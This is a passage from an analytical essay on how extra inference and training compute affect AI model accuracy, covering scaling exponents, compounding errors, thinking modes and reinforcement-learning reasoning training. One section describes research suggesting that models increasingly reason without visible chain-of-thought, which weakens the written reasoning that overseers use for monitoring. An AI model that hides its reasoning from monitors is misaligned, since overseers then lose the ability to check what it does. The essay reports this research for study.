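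AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These round figures don't fit the exponents above. If a one-minute task takes 10,000 tokens, even an exponent of 1 gives only 24 million for a 40-hour week. The round figures may describe typical runs instead of those that used the fewest tokens.

The exponent could be too low or too high. Tasks that no agent solved can't appear in the data, so the long tasks that do may have needed unusually little compute for their length, which would make the exponent too low. But agents probably solved the short tasks more often, and the least compute used across many successes tends to be lower than the least used across a few, which would make the exponent too high.

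*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) found similar exponents for mathematical programming puzzles, using a different measure of compute. It divided all the tokens a model used on a problem, including failed attempts, by the number of correct answers, and compared the result with the five fastest human times. The exponent relating the two was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.64 for GPT-5.4, 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.81 for GPT-5.2.

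They set out to test the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that the effort a search takes grows faster for machines than for people, which would mean an exponent above 1. Their result doesn't support his suggestion, but they included only problems that a model solved at least half the time. When they lowered that threshold to a quarter, GPT-5.4's exponent rose to 0.75. Unneeded checking on easy problems could also flatten the trend.

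A power law like this can explain why a benchmark's returns curve is smooth even though each task has a threshold, the minimum number of tokens the agent needs to have a chance of solving it. Suppose the times humans take on a test's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 minute to 1,000, which is three tenfold steps. If the power law's exponent is b, the thresholds cover 3b tenfold steps in tokens. If the agent also solves every task whose threshold it reaches, the score rises by 100/(3b) percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, which is 33 points for b = 1 and 48 for b = 0.7. An even spread of success rates has the same effect in repeated sampling.

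In practice, a budget that covers the solution that uses the fewest tokens isn't enough to solve a task reliably. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. That is a sixfold increase for a 20-fold larger budget, whereas the exponents in the table would allow at least a 20-fold increase. A longer task also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake.

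### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has N steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single error makes the task fail. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is p^N. Over 100 steps, raising p from 99% to 99.9% raises success from 37% to 90%. A benchmark made of single steps would show a gain of 0.9 points, which looks like a plateau.

The forum post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* used this calculation to argue that slow gains on short tests can justify exponentially growing compute. The post first described the improvement as exponential, but a commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that success is only a power of p. The commenter added that the longest feasible task does grow faster than linearly as p rises.

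Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula for that length. A model succeeds with probability s on tasks of up to

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

steps. For a 50% chance of success, H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a tenfold cut in errors allows tasks ten times as long. They also measured it on a simple task, in which the model looks up numbers in a list and adds them. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one answer with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, their accuracies per step are 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A difference of less than 0.2 points per step corresponds to an 18-fold difference in length.

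Long tasks still require a lot of compute. If halving the error rate takes ten times the compute per step, a task twice as long requires 20 times as much compute in total.

The argument also assumes that errors are independent, which Sinha and colleagues found to be false for models answering without a reasoning phase. When they spread the additions over many turns, accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. To find out why, they inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this was also true of larger models. The inserted errors did not reduce the accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

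This effect begins only after the first mistake, so it can't reduce the chance of a flawless run. It makes recovery less likely, which matters on tasks where mistakes can be corrected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that dependence between steps can also help. If half the runs have perfect accuracy and the other half have 98% accuracy per step, the average is still 99%, but 57% of 100-step runs succeed, compared with 37% if every run had 99% accuracy per step.

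Agents sometimes recover from mistakes, which reduces the effect of errors but doesn't eliminate it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used AI judges to examine agent runs that contained a mistake, and in 30.5% of them the agent recovered and solved the task. At that rate, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would complete 56% of 100-step tasks.

Data on real tasks roughly fit the simple model. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's results are explained well by a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would take to do the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord took this as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

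Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this. If half of the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and half have one of 4 hours, average success is 45% on one-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 45% at one hour would give only 4% at four hours, so the failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

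Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence. Zhao found that, for five frontier models in METR's earlier data, these runs suggest either that the failure rate rises during a task or that the time humans take is a loose measure of difficulty. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Small gains in accuracy per step matter more on longer tasks, but p^N, where p is the accuracy per step and N is the number of steps, is too crude to predict by how much.

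### How the middle moves

The studies suggest that extra compute helps most on problems a model solves sometimes, and adds little on those it already solves or cannot solve. Repeated sampling produces this pattern by definition when problems are sorted by success rate, but the travelling-salesman results show the contrast between solvable and very hard puzzles without such sorting.

Which problems are of middling difficulty depends on the model. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two independent runs. Newer models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks. The gains were significantly larger on harder tasks in FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the short cybersecurity tasks, but not in HLE or HealthBench. Part of the difference between easy and hard tasks is unavoidable, because older models already solved the easy ones and left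 little room for improvement.

As models improve, the same problem can go from hard to easy, which changes how much extra attempts help. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, making ten attempts instead of one raises the chance of at least one success by 9 points. The gain is 55 points for a model that solves it 10% of the time, and at most 10 points for one that solves it 90% of the time. A new model can therefore gain more from extra compute than its predecessor on a hard benchmark and less on an easy one, even if both models use the compute in the same way.

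## The same model with thinking switched on and off

Two models of different generations differ in size, training data and knowledge, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of extra compute. Hybrid reasoning models allow a cleaner comparison. *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) defines them as models with one set of weights that supports two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes a chain of thought before it responds, and in non-thinking mode it responds directly. The user chooses the mode with a setting or a short control token in the prompt.

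Comparing the same model with thinking on and off keeps the weights, the stored knowledge and the question constant, so it is the closest outsiders can get to a controlled experiment on reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because the developer has also trained the model to write differently in each mode.

### Gains by type of task

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with thinking on and off. The table shows its accuracy and average tokens per answer in each mode.

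| Task | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 24.0% (4,060 tokens) | 63.3% (11,390 tokens) | 39.3 | 88 |
| Easier mathematics (MATH-500) | 82.9% (960 tokens) | 92.8% (4,380 tokens) | 9.9 | 15 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 47.9% (1,360 tokens) | 59.1% (7,450 tokens) | 11.2 | 15 |

Thinking removed similar shares of the errors on the two mathematics benchmarks, 52% on the AIME and 58% on MATH-500. Their slopes differ more because MATH-500 had few errors left to remove. On GPQA, thinking removed only 22%. In Vals AI's GPQA tests, it removed 24% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors and 31% of Claude Opus 4.5's, so the smaller benefit on science questions isn't unique to Qwen. That pattern fits the idea that reasoning helps more with deriving an answer than with recalling a fact.

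The AIME slope of 88 is nearly three times the slope on the o1 chart, but it can't hold over a full tenfold increase, because a score that starts at 24% can rise by at most 76 points. The token count rose only 2.8-fold between the modes, and dividing the gain by such a small increase makes the slope look very steep.

Counting arithmetic operations instead of tokens lowers the slope somewhat. For models of similar design, *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* estimates that relating each token to the earlier ones takes about 12% of the operations at 4,000 tokens and 35% at 16,000. With those proportions, Qwen3-8B uses about 3.4 times as many operations per answer with thinking on as with it off, and the slope falls to about 74.

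On AIME, one thinking answer used as many tokens as 2.8 non-thinking answers. Repeated sampling with the same number of tokens would solve at most 54% of the problems (1 − 0.76^2.8), even with a perfect checker and problems of equal difficulty, which is when repeated attempts help most. Thinking solved 63%, so one longer chain did better than several short answers, at least on these 30 problems. On the other two tests, the same calculation gives an upper limit above 97%, so we can't tell from it which method is better there.

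### Pairs of models and levels of effort

Some developers release thinking and non-thinking versions of a model separately. The Pareto study tested several such pairs, as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at three effort levels. For each pair and for gpt-oss-20b, the table shows the scores from least reasoning to most.

| Comparison | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
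| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct to Thinking | 53.3% to 83.3% | 63.1% to 71.7% | 95.2% to 96.0% | 95.3% to 95.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, Instruct to Thinking | 50.0% to 76.7% | 52.0% to 63.1% | 93.2% to 94.4% | 92.3% to 94.5% |
| phi-4 to Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 20.0% to 70.0% | 56.6% to 33.8% | 80.8% to 90.6% | 91.2% to 84.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low to high effort | 43.3% to 80.0% | 55.0% to 70.7% | 89.6% to 95.4% | 92.2% to 92.9% |

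Only the gpt-oss row compares identical weights. In each other pair, the two models have the same number of layers, width and vocabulary, and their names suggest a shared pretrained base, although the study doesn't identify it. Their later training differs, so these gaps include the effects of both that training and longer answers.

The gain from thinking also varied by task in the Qwen3 pairs. Thinking added 27 to 30 points on the AIME, 9 to 11 on GPQA Diamond, and at most about 2 on the two easier mathematics sets. Qwen3-4B with thinking beat the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B without it by 23 points on the AIME, but only tied with it on GPQA Diamond. The larger model has about seven times as many parameters for storing facts, though it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

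The test setup can change the gap as much as the choice of task. Thinking adds 3 points to Qwen3-30B-A3B's GPQA Diamond score in the officially reported results, but nearly 9 in the Pareto study. That study sampled the reasoning models with some randomness and had the non-reasoning models always choose the most likely next token, so the reasoning phase wasn't the only difference between the runs.

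The phi-4 comparison needs even more caution. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, far below phi-4, but its official score is 68.9%. A fault in the run is a more likely explanation than reasoning making the model that much worse.

The three effort levels of gpt-oss-20b show more of the curve than an on/off switch can. On GPQA Diamond, returns diminished: going from low to medium effort added 13.6 points, and going from medium to high added 2.1. In an independent run of the AIME, the same steps added 13 and 23 points, which would mean increasing returns, but in the official scores they added 35 and 20, which would mean diminishing ones. The independent run used one answer to each of 30 problems, which is too little data to settle the shape of the curve.

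### Reasoning inside the answer

A model can still reason with thinking switched off. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote nearly 2,000 tokens per GPQA question in that setting, although the answer is a single letter. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe how Qwen3-8B handled an AIME geometry problem in both modes. In non-thinking mode, it left its reasoning block empty but worked through the problem in its response, writing "Wait — this is not correct" before giving the wrong answer, 51. In thinking mode, it found the correct answer, 113.

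Another model then classified the non-thinking answers of three Qwen3 models and labeled 92% to 100% of them as containing reasoning, depending on the model and test. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the non-thinking mode of released hybrid models as a softened form of thinking. The gap between modes therefore mostly measures the difference between moderate and large amounts of written reasoning, and understates the difference between some reasoning and none.

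Training one model in both modes could also weaken one of them. To check, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained three models from Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples each. They used only thinking examples for the first, only direct solutions for the second, and a mixture for the third, the hybrid.

| Test and training | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gap in points | Points per tenfold increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
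| MATH-500, separate models | 53.1% (430 tokens) | 86.7% (4,340 tokens) | 33.6 | 33 |
| MATH-500, hybrid | 77.4% (2,970 tokens) | 86.1% (4,540 tokens) | 8.7 | 47 |
| AIME 2024, separate models | 2.3% (580 tokens) | 33.3% (12,320 tokens) | 31.0 | 23 |
| AIME 2024, hybrid | 5.0% (850 tokens) | 29.3% (12,620 tokens) | 24.3 | 21 |

The hybrid's thinking mode lost half a point on MATH-500 and 4 points on the AIME. Sharing weights between the two modes may not have caused these losses, since only about 44,000 of the hybrid's training examples contained thinking. The non-thinking mode gained 24 points on MATH-500 but used seven times as many tokens.

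On MATH-500, the hybrid's gap is about a quarter of the gap between the separate models, but its slope is steeper, so thinking seems to have become less useful by the first measure and more useful by the second. The length of the non-thinking answers changed the most.

Developers can shorten non-thinking answers again by changing how they train the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues used more non-thinking examples and taught reasoning before combining the two modes. This cut the average non-thinking answer on MATH-500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 with little change in accuracy. Shorter non-thinking answers widen the token gap between the modes, which lowers the calculated slope even if both scores stay the same.

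### How far apart the two modes are

Liu and Honavar closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between thinking and non-thinking modes in three small hybrid models without changing the weights. They recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes each token) at one layer and subtracted the non-thinking average from the thinking average. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model answered 120 competition problems in non-thinking mode.

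The added accuracy came with longer answers that contained more phrases typical of reasoning. At the largest dose, one model hit its token limit more often, and its accuracy fell 4 points from its peak.

The same method can test claims that a new training technique has improved non-thinking mode. Liu and Honavar trained the models only in that mode, then subtracted the resulting shift towards thinking. In nine trained versions that had improved, 42% to 79% of the gain depended on this shift. The subtraction also made the answers more repetitive, so it may have done some general damage. But changes in a random direction left accuracy nearly the same, and reversing the shift raised accuracy in two versions that had shifted away from thinking and got worse.

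*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning, using changes to weights and to individual parts of the network. A new model's higher non-thinking score may therefore mean it reasons more in its answers, not that it can do more without reasoning. Publishing token counts for both modes would help distinguish these explanations.

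### Two points on an unknown curve

Even with accurate token counts, two modes give only two points on the curve of accuracy against tokens. If Qwen3-8B's thinking mode could reach 63% on the AIME with 6,000 tokens, the true curve would rise at a rate of more than 230 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens and then go flat. Thinking mode might also score below 24% when cut off at 4,000 tokens, because many reasoning chains would not have reached an answer. In that case, non-thinking mode would be the better choice at small budgets.

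To measure how accuracy changes with thinking length, an evaluator has to cap thinking mode at several lengths. The average length in an uncapped run is a poor substitute because the model determines it. With the same setting, Qwen3-8B's thinking mode used 2.6 times as many tokens per AIME problem as per MATH-500 problem.

Wrong answers also raise the average token count in thinking mode, so it overstates how many tokens a typical correct answer takes. The Pareto study reports that 97% of the 19 models it evaluated used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. No fraction of 19 rounds to 97%, so the figure presumably counts combinations of model and test.

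### Solving problems without visible working

In the comparisons so far, models could write out their working in at least one place. AISI has also tested what models can do without writing any. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this ability as a safety problem, because overseers often read a model's written reasoning to check what the model is doing. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), warns that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

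AISI measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by the estimated time a strong student competitor would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI had tested reached about 6 minutes at most. AIME problems take roughly 10 minutes each, so the best model's limit moved from below the AIME to well above it.

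Some researchers had noticed the change earlier. In September 2026, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed the model does less of its reasoning in visible text.

Part of the explanation is pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Researchers measure its success by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. An OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that lower perplexity and some changes to a model's architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

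draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation. A correlation across released models can't isolate the cause, since models with lower perplexity tend also to be newer and to differ in other ways. The mechanism is plausible, though. A model passes each token through a stack of layers before it writes the next one, and a better-trained stack may complete more steps of a solution in one pass.

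A model's architecture can also add computation without adding tokens. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. If so, some of its reasoning has moved from extra tokens to extra computation per token. A chart with tokens on the horizontal axis would leave out that computation, so the non-thinking mode would appear to use less compute than it does.

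### What this does to the gap

If thinking mode already solves nearly every problem in a test, better reasoning without visible text can only narrow the gap between the two modes. In a hypothetical test, the problems take people between 1 and 60 minutes, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and thinking mode solves them all. With thinking off, a model that can solve problems of up to 6 minutes scores 44%, which is 56 points below thinking mode, and one that can solve problems of up to 40 minutes scores 90%, which is 10 points below.

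On a harder test, the gap between scores with thinking on and off need not shrink. Suppose the problems range from 1 to 1,000 minutes, and better pretraining lengthens the longest problems the model can solve by the same factor in both modes, from 60 minutes to 400 with thinking on. Both scores then rise by 27 points, and the gap stays at 33 points. A shrinking gap on an old benchmark is therefore poor evidence that extra inference compute has stopped helping.

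On the ARC-AGI-3 games, going from no reasoning to max effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score by more than 27 points in the standard harness and by about 2 points in a harness where it already scored close to 100% without reasoning. Because a game takes many turns, a model with reasoning turned off can still learn from the result of each move.

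## Why reasoning training steepens the curve

Asking an ordinary model to think step by step before it answers improves its mathematics, but having it think longer after that usually adds little. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tried to raise such models' accuracy on AIME 2024 by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to finish and having it continue. After two rounds, accuracy rose from 13.3% to 15.6% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and from 15.6% to 18.9% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In the second round, both models kept the same answer more than 80% of the time. On the o1 chart, by contrast, accuracy rises 60 points over a hundredfold increase in compute.

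A rising curve alone doesn't show that a model can use extra length. Wu also cut models off at various token limits and made them answer at once. Accuracy rose with the limit for every model tested, including the two ordinary ones, because a higher limit lets more solutions finish. But Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rarely needs more than about 1,000 tokens, so its curve stops rising there, while a reasoning model's curve can keep rising for tens of thousands.

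### Sample, check, reinforce

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training that produces this difference. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1's predecessor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by using reinforcement learning alone to train a base model, which has only learned to predict text.

At each training step, the model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checks them, for example by comparing a number with the answer key or running code against tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. (DeepSeek also rewarded answers in the right format.) The training algorithm then compares each answer's reward r with the others for the same question:

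A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The next step starts from the adjusted model. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every A is zero and that question does not contribute to the adjustment.

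DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its accuracy with a majority vote reached 86.7%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward didn't depend on length.

Answers likely grow longer during training for two reasons. First, if answers that include a check or a second approach are correct more often, training makes those steps more common, and they use tokens. Second, training penalizes wrong answers, and *e3* (2025) attributes most of the growth in length to this penalty. When a model stops early with a wrong answer, the update may make stopping at that point less likely.

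Making answers longer isn't enough to raise accuracy. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding length directly made answers much longer but hardly changed accuracy. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 68% to 80% as answers grew to an average of over 20,000 tokens, but this correlation doesn't establish that length caused the improvement. R1-Zero provides slightly better evidence of a causal effect, because both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

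### Learning to correct mistakes

Reasoning training may steepen the curve by teaching a model to check its work and backtrack. DeepSeek noticed that partway through training, R1-Zero suddenly began using the word "wait" more often in its reasoning.

A model would gain more from extra reasoning if training taught it to correct more of its wrong answers and spoil fewer of its right ones. Suppose a model reconsiders its answers repeatedly, and each round corrects a share f of the wrong ones and spoils a share b of the right ones. Its accuracy then approaches f/(f + b). A model that starts at 30%, corrects 5% and spoils 10% levels off at 33%, so extra rounds add little. If training raises f to 20% and cuts b to 2%, accuracy rises from 30% to 73% after five rounds and eventually levels off at 91%.

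Wu's results resemble the first case. Several models switched back and forth between right and wrong answers as more "Waits" were added. Adding the word from outside is easier than getting a model to notice a real mistake.

Reinforcement learning may have made checking and backtracking more frequent and more accurate rather than introduced them. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and some of that text presumably already contained checking and backtracking.

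### A thousand examples

If the ability is already present, a small amount of training might bring it out. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this by using supervised fine-tuning, without rewards, to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate a Google Gemini model's reasoning on 1,000 questions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%.

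They then varied the length of the reasoning with a method they call budget forcing. To shorten it, they inserted the marker that ends the thinking phase. To lengthen it, they replaced that marker with "Wait" when the model produced it. Forced continuation raised the score to 56.7%, and the curve flattened after about six repetitions. Replacing the marker too often could trap the model in a loop.

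The gain from 50.0% to 56.7% is two problems out of 30. Most of the rise in the published curve comes from the low-compute end, where Muennighoff and colleagues stopped the model early, so Wu argues that the curve only superficially resembles o1's. The jump from 26.7% to 50.0% is more impressive. The choice of training examples seems to have mattered more than their number, since 1,000 random ones gave 36.7% and all 59,000 in the original collection gave 53.3%.

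Muennighoff and colleagues also compared their model with majority voting over up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model, and voting remained less accurate. They took this as support for serial over parallel compute. But the two methods used different models, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to serial compute alone. Voting also discards correct answers that are rare, so the comparison can't show whether the original model was able to find the solutions at all.

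### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test that in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

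In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Training increased both the number of problems the model nearly always solved and the number it never solved.

| | Success rates on the two problems | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% and 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
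| After training | 90% and 0% | 45% | 50% |

So reinforcement learning can flatten the curve for repeated attempts even if it steepens the curve for longer reasoning. Comparing equal numbers of attempts may also favour the trained model. If the trained model's answers are three times as long, the base model could make three attempts with about the same compute as one of the trained model's.

The base models reach correct answers through valid reasoning, not just lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues took the hardest GSM8K problems the base model had solved, read the reasoning behind its correct answers, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two AIME problems.

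*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern on easy problems. It identified 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before that training, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. It succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts on average, so the result is weak evidence about problems far beyond a model's reach.

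*MATH-Beyond* (2025) consists of problems that base models fail to solve in 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning made only a modest share of them solvable. Models trained on a stronger model's reasoning did much better, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that such training raises pass@k at every k. *s1* also used this kind of training, so its gain may not have come entirely from an ability the model already had.

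*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a clear exception. It tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a family of puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS. Before training, the model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. The training is hard to describe as making existing solutions more likely, because none appeared in the first 12,800 attempts.

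The training loop can account for both results. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of 16 answers has an 81% chance of including a correct one. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to 1.6%, so the model almost never has a correct answer to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that the hardest problems need some outside structure, such as a sequence of easier problems, before rewards can help.

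Even when training only brings out an existing ability, it can replace a great deal of inference compute. A model that finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts needs 1,000 attempts on average. If training raises its success rate to 50%, it needs two. The trained model is also useful when nobody can check the answers, a benefit that pass@k doesn't measure.

### When training flattens the curve

Another explanation for the steeper curve is that reinforcement learning lets a model use longer reasoning. If so, the limit on answer length during training should affect where the curve levels off. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models that could already reason at length. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, then measured its accuracy on the AIME at several budgets.

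| Token budget | Before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The training raised accuracy by 41 points at 8,000 tokens but lowered it by 22 points at 64,000. It reduced the slope between those two budgets from about 77 points per tenfold increase in tokens to about 7.

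The likely cause is that training gave no reward to answers that reached the limit, even those on the way to a correct solution, so the models learned to finish early. With 64,000 tokens available, the trained models averaged about 6,200 per problem, down from 27,300 before training. Zavidnyi and colleagues got a similar effect without reinforcement learning by fine-tuning on reasoning they had cut short, but not on reasoning that was naturally short. Training on the easier GSM8K problems, where fewer answers hit the limit, lowered accuracy by only 7 points at 64,000 tokens.

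They also tried to restore longer reasoning in a version trained at a 4,000-token limit by removing its final answer and adding "Wait" up to four times. The model used about 2,600 more tokens, but its AIME score at the 64,000-token budget didn't change. So besides learning to stop early, it had lost some of its ability to use the extra tokens.

The accuracy loss was much smaller on graduate science questions. On GPQA Diamond, the version with the 8,000-token limit lost 2 points at the largest budget but used less than half as many tokens, so many of the original model's tokens seem to have been unnecessary.

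These are small models, and larger ones may respond differently. But *e3* found a similar plateau in several existing reasoning models, which gained almost nothing when their budget rose from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times their training limit. Reinforcement learning steepens the curve only if it trains the model at long enough lengths.

### Better answers or longer ones

Training can also improve accuracy at a fixed length. *BudgetThinker* (2025) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning beat a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning at every token budget tested.

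Ord tried to separate this gain from the effect of longer reasoning. He compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, assuming that Claude 3.7 was Claude 3.5 plus reasoning training. He drew a trend line through Claude 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and used it to estimate its score at the length of Claude 3.5's answers. The difference between the models' scores at that length is the gain from better reasoning. The rest of the improvement came from answers up to about 30 times as long.

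| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

If Claude 3.7 had other improvements as well, the gain from reasoning training at equal length would be even smaller than the table shows.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which supplied the data, had split the improvement more evenly. It estimated that about ten times as much pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement, and attributed roughly half of that factor (on a logarithmic scale) to training and half to longer thinking. But it counted the whole gain of Claude 3.7 with thinking off as an effect of training, even though the model wrote two to three times as many tokens in that mode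 as Claude 3.5. Ord's method attributes the gain from those extra tokens to length.

One objection to both splits is that training produces the ability to use more length. A full comparison needs four scores, one for each model at each reasoning length, but nobody measured Claude 3.5 with reasoning 30 times as long. If it would have gained nothing from the extra length, training added 6 points on MATH at the short length and 34 at the long one, and the 28 points in the table depend on both training and length. Wu's attempts to make ordinary models continue suggest that it would have gained little. Ord himself says that training unlocked the longer reasoning. His split is still useful for working out costs, because a user pays for the extra length with every answer.

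Ord also compared the training and inference panels of the o1 chart. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%. That is 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase, roughly half the gain from a tenfold increase in inference compute. At these rates, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much training compute or 100 times as much inference compute. The training panel may overstate the benefit of training, because answers usually get longer as training proceeds and part of the gain could come from the extra tokens.

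### How far the training can grow

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argued that the compute used for reasoning training could not keep growing at its early pace. OpenAI had used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and released o3 four months after o1. If developers kept increasing this compute tenfold every few months, it would match the total used in the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow.

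The argument rested partly on an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10^23 operations and 2 trillion tokens. The largest training runs used over 10^26 operations, about 170 times as many. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in 7 to 11 months.

The token estimate was probably too high. Even if all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's answers had reached the length limit, they would total only about 0.2 trillion tokens. The comparison isn't exact because R1 went through separate training stages. A tenfold overestimate would add another three to five months to the forecast.

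In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had already spent as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to doing the same. He expected another jump or two from reinforcement learning before further increases in compute became too expensive.

The scores don't show the slowdown that might have followed. On ARC-AGI-2, the best result rose from under 9% in June 2025 to 95.8% in November 2026. That doesn't refute the argument about compute, because better data, algorithms and pretraining could all have contributed, and Epoch AI had said that progress might continue for such reasons. Without the developers' figures for reinforcement-learning compute, outsiders can't tell whether accuracy rises more steeply with that compute than it did for o1.

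Epoch AI also warned that developers might run short of suitable problems. This becomes more pressing as models improve, because in this kind of training a model learns nothing from questions it always answers correctly. Developers need a continuing supply of problems that a model solves only some of the time and that a program can check.

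## Tasks where more compute gives nothing or does harm

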